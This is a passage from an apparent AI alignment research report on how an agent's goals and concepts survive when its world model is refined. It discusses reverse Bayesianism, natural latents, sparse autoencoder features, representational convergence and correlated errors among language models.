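$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}=\frac{\pi'(E(s))}{\pi'(E(s'))}.$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the old and new probabilities, and $E(s)$ is the set of new states that came from $s$. This is called *reverse Bayesianism*. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person who rules out some possibilities shifts their probability proportionally to the ones that remain. In reverse Bayesianism, a person who becomes aware of new possibilities shifts probability to them proportionally from the old ones.

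If a discovery only divides old states, their probabilities must still add up to 1, so keeping the ratios between them the same keeps each probability the same. The agreed weight can then only stay the same or fall, as the agreed set does in the proof. If the discovery adds states, the agreed weight can rise or fall. Suppose the agreed weight is 60 percent and new states take half of the probability. The old agreed states now have 30 percent and the old disputed states 20 percent. The new agreed weight could be anything from 30 to 80 percent, depending on how much the interpretations agree about the new states.

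The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine anyone's initial probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the rule, but an agent still can't use the rule to work out how much agreement to expect after the next discovery.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that rational people sometimes break the rule. They imagine someone who knows that her local cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than before, although she has only divided her old possibilities.

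Suppose that two readings of "a relaxing film" both exclude thrillers but disagree about comedies, and that she first considered the two genres equally likely. She now gives easy language a probability of 90 percent, and thinks that 70 percent of easy films and 30 percent of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller, and with it the agreed weight, therefore rises from 50 to 66 percent, although the readings still disagree about every comedy.

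A defender of the rule could reply that she should have taken the owner's character into account from the start, so she is correcting a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have made the inference before she realised that language was one way a film can be difficult. Another defence is that she first becomes aware of the distinction and keeps the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call the second step odd, because nothing prompts it. Their objection seems a little hasty, since people often notice a possibility some time before they work out what follows from it.

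Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into two stages, but different ones: an agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the revised set. Roussos argues, in response to counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, that a rule for the second stage needs a theory of the first. Schipper (2025) shows that even slight doubt can produce an apparent violation. Someone slightly unsure of her original probabilities may replace them altogether when she becomes aware of something new, and an observer would then see the ratios change.

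The film example seems convincing, and it limits what the proof can support. The proof uses no probabilities, so it still shows that no disputed state covered by the old model becomes agreed. But an agent can't infer that the total probability of the agreed states will fall, because a new distinction may be evidence about which old states are likely.

Steele and Stefánsson draw the stronger conclusion from such cases that growing awareness replaces the whole set of possibilities and changes how the old propositions relate to one another. They think there is therefore no general way to separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it leaves alone. If the same is true of goals, it may not always be clear what it means for an old interpretation to survive "unchanged". The justices in *Olmstead* had that problem when they disagreed about which old category a wiretap belonged to. The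 problem is less serious when a litre of gas turns out to be a litre of nitrogen, since nobody doubts which old state it came from.

### What an average leaves open

Karni and Vierø carry over values as well as probabilities. They require people to rank gambles over the old outcomes as they did before a discovery. This condition covers only outcomes on both the old and new lists, so it doesn't apply when the discovery divides an old outcome.

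Suppose a gardener values an unlabelled tulip bulb at 10. She then learns that half of the bulbs grow red flowers and half grow white ones. Giving both kinds a value of 10 would treat colour as irrelevant, which she may not want to do. A weaker requirement is that the old value be the average of the new ones, weighted by probability:

$$U(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,V(t_i).$$

This is one equation with $n$ unknowns, so $n-1$ of the values remain free. For red and white bulbs, any pair that adds up to 20 fits, such as (10, 10), (20, 0) or (0, 20).

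These pairs lead to the same decisions as long as the shop sells only unlabelled bulbs, because every purchase is an even gamble between the two colours. Learning about the colours created the ambiguity, but it affects decisions only once the shop sorts its bulbs and the buyer can choose a colour.

The average constrains the values of rare cases least. Suppose the average is 10, all values lie between 0 and 20, and only 1 percent of the bulbs grow white flowers. A white bulb could then be worth anything from 0 to 20, while a red one must be worth between 9.9 and 10.1. So an old goal can fix the value of the common case almost exactly and still leave the value of a rare one completely open. This is a problem if people later learn to produce the rare case on purpose.

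The more distinctions a new model makes, the more values the old goal leaves undetermined. Ten two-valued features divide a state into 1,024 parts and leave 1,023 values undetermined. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value, only ten are undetermined, but we can't confirm that assumption from the old goal.

Old judgements about different mixtures can fill some of the gap. Suppose the gardener also bought bulbs from a second shop, where three quarters were red, and had learned to value those at 12. Her two judgements give

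$$\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12 w=10,\qquad \tfrac34 r+\tfrac14 w=12,$$

and so $r=14$ and $w=6$. She preferred red flowers before she could tell the bulbs apart. The calculation works only if colour was the reason for the difference. If the second shop also stored its bulbs better, the equations would wrongly credit the improvement to the red ones.

### Why the order matters

Armstrong found that an agent can reach the same final model by two routes but notice an ambiguity on only one of them. In his example, the training environment contains only red cubes and blue eggs, and the agent's goal is to count red objects. The wider environment also contains red eggs and blue cubes.

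An agent might move to the wider environment while it can still see only colour. "Count the red objects" extends to the new surroundings in one natural way. When the agent later learns to see shape, its inherited goal already counts red eggs, so "count the cubes" no longer fits. The agent therefore regards the remaining interpretations as agreeing on all four kinds of object.

Suppose instead that it learns to see shape during training. Every red object in training is a cube, so both rules fit. When it later meets red eggs and blue cubes, the rules disagree about them, so the agreement region covers two of the four kinds of object.

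This doesn't contradict the proof, because the agent that saw only colour settled on one interpretation at its first step and so never had two to preserve. Armstrong therefore recommends that an AI compare its latest model directly with the original training environment rather than with its own intermediate versions of the goal.

His advice seems right if the agent extended the goal by itself, because its judgment about red eggs reflects only what it could see. But if the person who set the goal had looked at some red eggs along the way and confirmed that they counted, following his advice would throw away those confirmations. The agent should keep them and discard its own guesses, so it needs to record which judgments came from the person.

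### How fast the region shrinks

The cases differ greatly in how quickly disagreement spreads, and in whether finer distinctions or a wider range of achievable states caused it.

| Case | What exposes the disagreement | How it grows | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubes and bleggs | newly visible features | exponentially, if the features fail independently | finer distinctions |
| Mass | higher speed | with the square of the speed | wider reach |
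| Death | the ventilator | suddenly | wider reach, then finer tests |
| Species | more DNA data | fast at first, then levelling off, with some reversals | finer distinctions |
| Happiness | a longer list to choose from | slowly | wider reach |
| Learned systems | new surroundings or a new strategy | often suddenly | changed inputs or wider reach |

For mass, the gap between the two candidates at low speed is about $v^2/2c^2$, so doubling the speed quadruples it. The gap has no term proportional to velocity because a body has the same relativistic mass whether it moves left or right. Any two quantities that are equal at rest and share this symmetry will agree unusually well at low speeds and separate faster and faster as speed increases. More precise measurement also exposes the gap, although it doesn't give anyone the ability to move anything.

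With measures of happiness, the gap grows much more slowly as the list of lives gets longer. If two measures have a correlation of 0.9, the best of a hundred lives by one measure scores about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the other. For the best of a million lives, the gap is about half a standard deviation.

The criteria for death began to conflict suddenly, when the ventilator created patients who met some of them but not others. Later tests of the hypothalamus divided these patients further without creating any more. DNA comparisons did the same for species, revealing differences that already existed between populations.

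A slow change is easier to predict. With a good enough instrument, a physicist could detect the difference between the two masses at moderate speeds and work out how large it would be at higher speeds. But a doctor in 1940 could have examined every patient in the hospital without learning how often the criteria would conflict thirty years later.

### What the shrinkage costs a cautious agent

How much value an agent loses by acting only where the interpretations agree depends on which options that rules out. Suppose it has a million options whose values are independent and normally distributed, and that whether the interpretations agree on an option is unrelated to its value. The best of the million averages about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If each new feature halves the number of agreed options, about a thousand remain after ten features, and the best of them still averages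 3.2. After nineteen features only two remain, and the better one averages 0.6. The agent therefore loses value fairly slowly for many features, then quickly loses most of what is left.

That calculation is probably too optimistic, because interpretations tend to disagree most about extreme options, and the best option is usually extreme. A spacecraft that had to keep the mass of its cargo constant to within 1 percent, as measured from Earth, could not exceed 0.14c, so it would need at least thirty years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. This limit doesn't constrain spacecraft today, since none has reached even a hundredth of that speed. But a hospital that applied the same policy to the word "dead" would immediately lose nearly all its deceased donors.

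A cautious agent does worst when it becomes able to affect more of the world without learning to make finer distinctions. If the robot with a reason to paint bleggs red sees only colour, it finds no ambiguity in its goal. If it can also see shape, its interpretations agree on a smaller share of the possible objects. It now recognises a painted blegg as a red egg, about which its interpretations disagree, so it leaves the blegg alone.

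## Which concepts stay shared when the model is refined

Refining a model makes only some concepts ambiguous. "Red object" gained a second reading when the robot learned to see shape, but "hot bath" kept its single reading when people learned that matter consists of atoms. If an agent could tell in advance which of its concepts would keep a single meaning, it could state its goals in those terms and refine its model with much less risk. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers a partial test. It gives conditions under which an agent can be sure that one of its concepts is also present, in some form, in the model of another agent that explains the same observations differently. The other agent could be a person from another culture, an AI system or a later scientist with a better theory.

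### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a rash. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree on the probability of every possible observation. They may still explain what they see with different latents. Alice wants to know whether she could always work out the value of her latent from the value of Bob's.

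Her latent $\Lambda$ has to meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that it accounts for all the dependence between the two parts, so that once Alice knows $\Lambda$, learning about $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions *natural*. This is stricter than the requirement for a natural interpretation, which only has to be simple and free of arbitrary exceptions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in a distant one.

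The main theorem is that any latent mediating between the two parts determines any latent redundant across them. Both parts reveal the redundant latent, so it is part of the information they share, and the mediator accounts for all of that information. So if Bob's latent mediates, it determines Alice's natural latent.

The converse also holds. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it trivially accounts for everything that $X_1$ could reveal about $X_2$. He can also use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be computable from whatever latent Bob chooses, it must therefore be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

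Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem comes with error terms measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that the two parts still share once we know the mediator $\Lambda$, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty about the redundant latent $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing one part. Then the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once we know $\Lambda$ satisfies

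$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell test this with an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winning side of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side, and it actually leaves about 0.04.

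### How finely to describe a coin

They also consider 1,000 rolls of a die. Either half of the rolls gives nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, so they expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent. They give no figures, but we can calculate how good the approximation is for 1,000 flips of a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely beforehand.

Five hundred flips reveal a coin's bias only to within about two percentage points, so the exact bias is not redundant and Alice has to round it. The table shows three ways to do this.

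| What Alice records about the coin | Bits needed to state it | Bits still unknown after seeing one half | Bits the halves still share once she knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| which side it favours | 1 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| which tenth its bias falls in | 3.3 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| which hundredth its bias falls in | 6.6 | 2.8 | almost none |

The coarse description does better on redundancy and the fine one does better on mediation, but none of the three comes close to meeting both conditions. Flipping the coin more often doesn't help much. With a million flips, either half would determine the coin's bias to two decimal places to within 0.15 bits, but the halves would also share another 1.9 bits of information about further decimals.

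If Bob's latent mediates, Alice's concept only has to be redundant to translate into his model. Her belief that the coin favours heads therefore translates, but her estimate of the bias to the nearest hundredth might mean little to him. Newtonian mass is a similar case. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" stayed true under relativity, but a Newtonian who gave a fast electron's mass to three digits would now have to specify which mass he meant.

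### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only observations that both agents predict alike, which makes it much less useful for goals than it first appears. Suppose every object is either a rube (a red cube) or a blegg (a blue egg). An object's type is then a perfect natural latent, because either colour or shape reveals it, and once we know the type, neither feature gives us more information about the other. But in this world "red", "cube" and "rube" are three names for the same variable. They first differ when a red egg appears, which had probability zero in the model where the theorem's conditions held.

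The conditions become more informative once some mixed objects have turned up. Suppose rubes and bleggs are equally common and each feature is wrong in 1 percent of objects, independently of the rest. The type still explains every connection between the features, and a single feature leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the type. Colour no longer explains every connection, because shape still helps predict texture once we know the colour: a red cube is almost certainly smooth, while a red egg is as likely to be furred as smooth. The conditions therefore favour the hidden type over any single feature, which supports something like a majority vote of the features. This improves on asking which rule is simplest, but it still gives the wrong answer if the factory owner wanted palladium, which is one particular feature and not the type.

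Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. If they describe pure rubes and bleggs by colour and by "match", a feature that every familiar object has, they cannot infer the type from match. The type is therefore no longer redundant, even though the objects are the same.

The theorem doesn't imply that people value natural latents. "Dead" was close to a natural latent until the ventilator removed the redundancy between heart, lungs and brain. Other things people care about were never redundant. For example, if a stranger secretly reads somebody's diary and puts it back, the only trace may be in the stranger's memory, but the owner would mind a great deal.

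De Blanc's agent had to keep a region at a given temperature, a goal that carries over more easily to a refined model. If the agent's new quantum model makes the same predictions about separate chunks of gas and explains how they are connected, it must contain the temperature in some form. This holds only while the gas is in equilibrium. In a lit fluorescent tube, the electrons are at more than 10,000 degrees while the gas around them is barely warm, so an agent managing the tube would have to decide which temperature to control.

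Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. They are optimistic partly because concepts seem to be widely shared in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to represent things in similar ways. Researchers have since tested the last two claims more closely.

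### Larger dictionaries for the same network

When a language model reads a word, its activity at any one layer is a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites that list using a dictionary of *features*, each of which is a direction in the space of possible activity. It approximates the activity $x$ as

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so only a few dozen out of thousands are usually active at once. Many of them respond to something recognisable, such as chemistry or the names of women.

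The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the same network can be described in finer and finer detail without being changed. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary three features replaced it, one for letters in base64, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. This is called *feature splitting*, and it is often harmless by the standards of earlier sections. If the three new features together cover exactly what the old one covered, "avoid base64" still has only one reading, just as "red" did when familiar rubes came in two shades.

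Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, checked whether dictionaries of different sizes describe the same concepts. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, doubling the size from 768 features up to 98,304. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the layer's activity, it carried information the smaller one lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something already there, and they could swap it for its counterpart.

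Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted the features by how closely their directions matched. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10 percent. The other 879 were mostly versions of features it already had. By contrast, 94 percent of features had a close match when the researchers compared dictionaries of the same size. These dictionaries therefore share far more features at the same level of detail than across levels. The exact counts depend on the threshold for a close match, which the researchers set after exploring the data.

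Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and needs only one, so the penalty on activity favours it. To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second, small autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke down the feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the larger dictionary's features is unexplained.

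They conclude that no dictionary size yields the true list of a network's concepts, and that researchers should pick whatever size suits the task. The evidence comes from two small models, but the finding is still a problem for anyone who hoped to look up "harm" or "honesty" in a network's dictionary and attach a goal to the entry, because a dictionary of another size may not contain that entry.

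### Keeping the general feature

A subtler failure, called *feature absorption*, does create a second reading. A general feature survives in the larger dictionary but stops responding to cases that now have their own features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one responded to "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because "Lily" now had its own feature. If someone had written a rule using the old feature and carried it over by matching directions, the new rule would cover female words other than "Lily". Natural interpretations leave out arbitrary exceptions like this one, but here nobody wrote the exception and the feature's label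 doesn't show it.

Their remedy is to train several nested dictionaries at once. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activity as well as they can by themselves, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The early features have to represent "Lily" themselves, because the smallest dictionary doesn't include the later ones.

The test used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and features for the first letter of a word. With 40 features active on average, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar dictionary without nesting. The nested dictionary needed one feature per letter, while the ordinary one spread the information over three. But the nested dictionary explained 70 percent of the variation in the network's activity instead of 72 percent, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

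Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared nested dictionaries with ordinary ones trimmed to their most important features. The nested dictionaries reconstructed the activity better at every size tested, but the features of the trimmed ones were easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues had found the two kinds about equally interpretable. The case for nesting therefore depends more on its keeping general features whole than on its making individual features clearer.

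In this report's terms, a nested dictionary keeps the old states alongside the new ones, so it preserves the map $q$ from new to old. People often do this too. For example, someone who learns to recognise labradors still thinks of them as dogs.

### Splitting as a product of the method

Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that ordinary sparse autoencoders can't keep "dog" and "labrador" together in this way. He proves that in the best possible dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. A labrador feature would break this rule because every labrador is a dog.

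Suppose the network represents a labrador by adding two perpendicular directions, "dog" and "labrador", each with strength 1. Using a separate feature for each direction takes 2 units of activity. A single feature along their sum describes the same thing with $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4. The dictionary therefore scores better with a combined feature for labradors and a "dog" feature that stays inactive on them, even if the network itself represents every labrador as a dog.

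The same reasoning applies to any input that activates two features, so if the dictionary is large enough, the process continues until each input has its own entry (or shares one with inputs that lie in the same direction). The dictionary then lists examples rather than concepts. This is like letting rules pick out individual rubes, and the agreement region shrinks for the same reason to the objects already seen.

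Dorrell checked a real autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations of the rule among about 14 million pairs of features. He did find violations when he applied the same dictionary to computer code or to French and German text, so features don't satisfy the rule automatically. His proof describes an ideal dictionary, whereas real autoencoders are restricted in how they compute their features. He also tested the rule only on pairs and small groups of features.

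Feature splitting is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a general concept. Researchers can use nested dictionaries to recover "starts with S" from the network's activity, but this doesn't show that the network uses the concept as a unit. Dorrell says it is still unclear whether networks represent information as sums of separate features at all.

### Do stronger models think more like people?

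So far the network has stayed fixed while researchers refined their description of it. A more capable network might also have concepts that are easier or harder for people to recognise. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a conjecture about this by Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

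On this account, intelligibility falls, rises and falls again as models improve. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to some data, are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Stronger models are clearer because they can express the real concepts. Olah's evidence was that he found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet from 2012. He expected the improvement to last until roughly human-level performance, after which models would develop concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien. Hubinger thought the final decline might disappear if the person inspecting the model had AI help.

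If Olah is right, an AI system's interpretation of an inherited goal might move closer to ours for a long time before moving away. Good agreement during that time would not warn us of the later divergence. The conjecture rests on little evidence, since two image classifiers can support at most one stretch of the curve.

Early comparisons with people gave mixed results. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on much more data often made mistakes more like people's, although a large gap remained. A year later Manoj Kumar and colleagues found that as classifiers became more accurate, they matched people's judgements of which pictures look alike better up to a point, then worse. This looks like the last part of Olah's curve, but the decline began much earlier than he expected, in classifiers that were far from the most accurate of their day. Both studies cover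 only images and old systems, but they compare machines with people, which most of the better-known recent evidence does not.

### Convergence among machines

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. As evidence, they showed that the representations of language models, trained on text, and vision models, trained on pictures, became more alike as the models improved.

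One way to measure this uses about a thousand pictures and their captions. A vision model represents each picture as a point in a space, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, researchers find the ten nearest pictures, then count how many of their captions are among the ten nearest to the first picture's caption. Two unrelated models would overlap by about 1 percent. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points.

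Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to reality. Representations with more dimensions score higher on many global similarity measures, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have far more opportunities to match by chance.

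To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recorded the best score each time, and counted only what the real pairing added. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a standard global measure of similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards only 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to which, and not on the overall arrangement. (A correlation of 0.45 is still something, so "largely disappears", as they put it, is a little strong.)

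*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the global measures use distances or something like them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the points into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links two models share. This measure also rose with capability after the correction.

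They then added a demand that the models agree about the length of each shared link, giving a link with relative lengths $d_1$ and $d_2$ the weight

$$e^{-|\ln d_1-\ln d_2|/\tau}.$$

A smaller $\tau$ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link keeps 91 percent of its weight at $\tau=1$ and almost none at $\tau=0.01$. As they lowered $\tau$, the similarity fell and the trend with capability flattened, both locally and globally. At the strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$, a link loses almost all its weight if the lengths differ by even a tenth of a percent, so failure there shows very little. The gradual weakening at larger values of $\tau$ is more informative.

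Together, the two papers suggest that capable networks increasingly agree about which things resemble each other, but agree much less about how closely. This is encouraging for translating rough categories but less so for goals, because the boundary of a category depends on how far a case can be from the typical ones and still count. Two doctors could agree that a patient on a ventilator is more like a corpse than a sleeper is, and still disagree about whether the patient is dead. The tests also used ordinary pictures and captions, so they can't show what happens to the models' categories in unfamiliar states.

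### Shared mistakes

Comparing models' mistakes is another way to test whether stronger models think alike, because a question usually has one right answer but several wrong ones. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because more accurate models will agree more often even if their errors are unrelated. In that case, two models that are each right on 60 percent of questions will both be right on 36 percent, and two that are each right on 90 percent will both be right on 81 percent.

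*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that corrects for this, and reports that similarity still rises strongly with capability. Harder questions explain little of the trend, which is stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks only at questions that both models get wrong and counts how often they choose the same wrong answer. By that measure too, more accurate models are more alike, as are models from the same developer. This test can overstate shared misconceptions, since some wrong answers are nearly right and two good models might both choose one because each understands most of the question.

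More recent tests show how large the overlap can be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made no real difference. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier research in which people answered different questions. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent at a correlation of 0.77, compared with more than half at 0.2.

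*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Shared errors are probably not the only reason, because a majority vote also counts the weaker models equally with the best one.

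None of this shows whether the models' concepts are getting closer to people's or further from them. Fifteen models may share a mistake that most law students also make, because both learned it from the same textbooks, or one that no student would make. Geirhos and colleagues distinguished these possibilities for images, and found that even classifiers trained in very different ways tended to make the same mistakes, while people made different ones. Models can therefore come to agree with each other on concepts that people don't share.

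Shared errors can mislead an agent that uses several models to find where interpretations of its goal agree. Suppose each of three models misinterprets the goal in 10 percent of unusual cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in one such case in a thousand. If their errors coincide, all three are wrong in one in ten, and the agent sees them agree each time. As models share more errors, the region where they agree with each other can grow while the region where they agree with the person who set the goal stays the same or shrinks.
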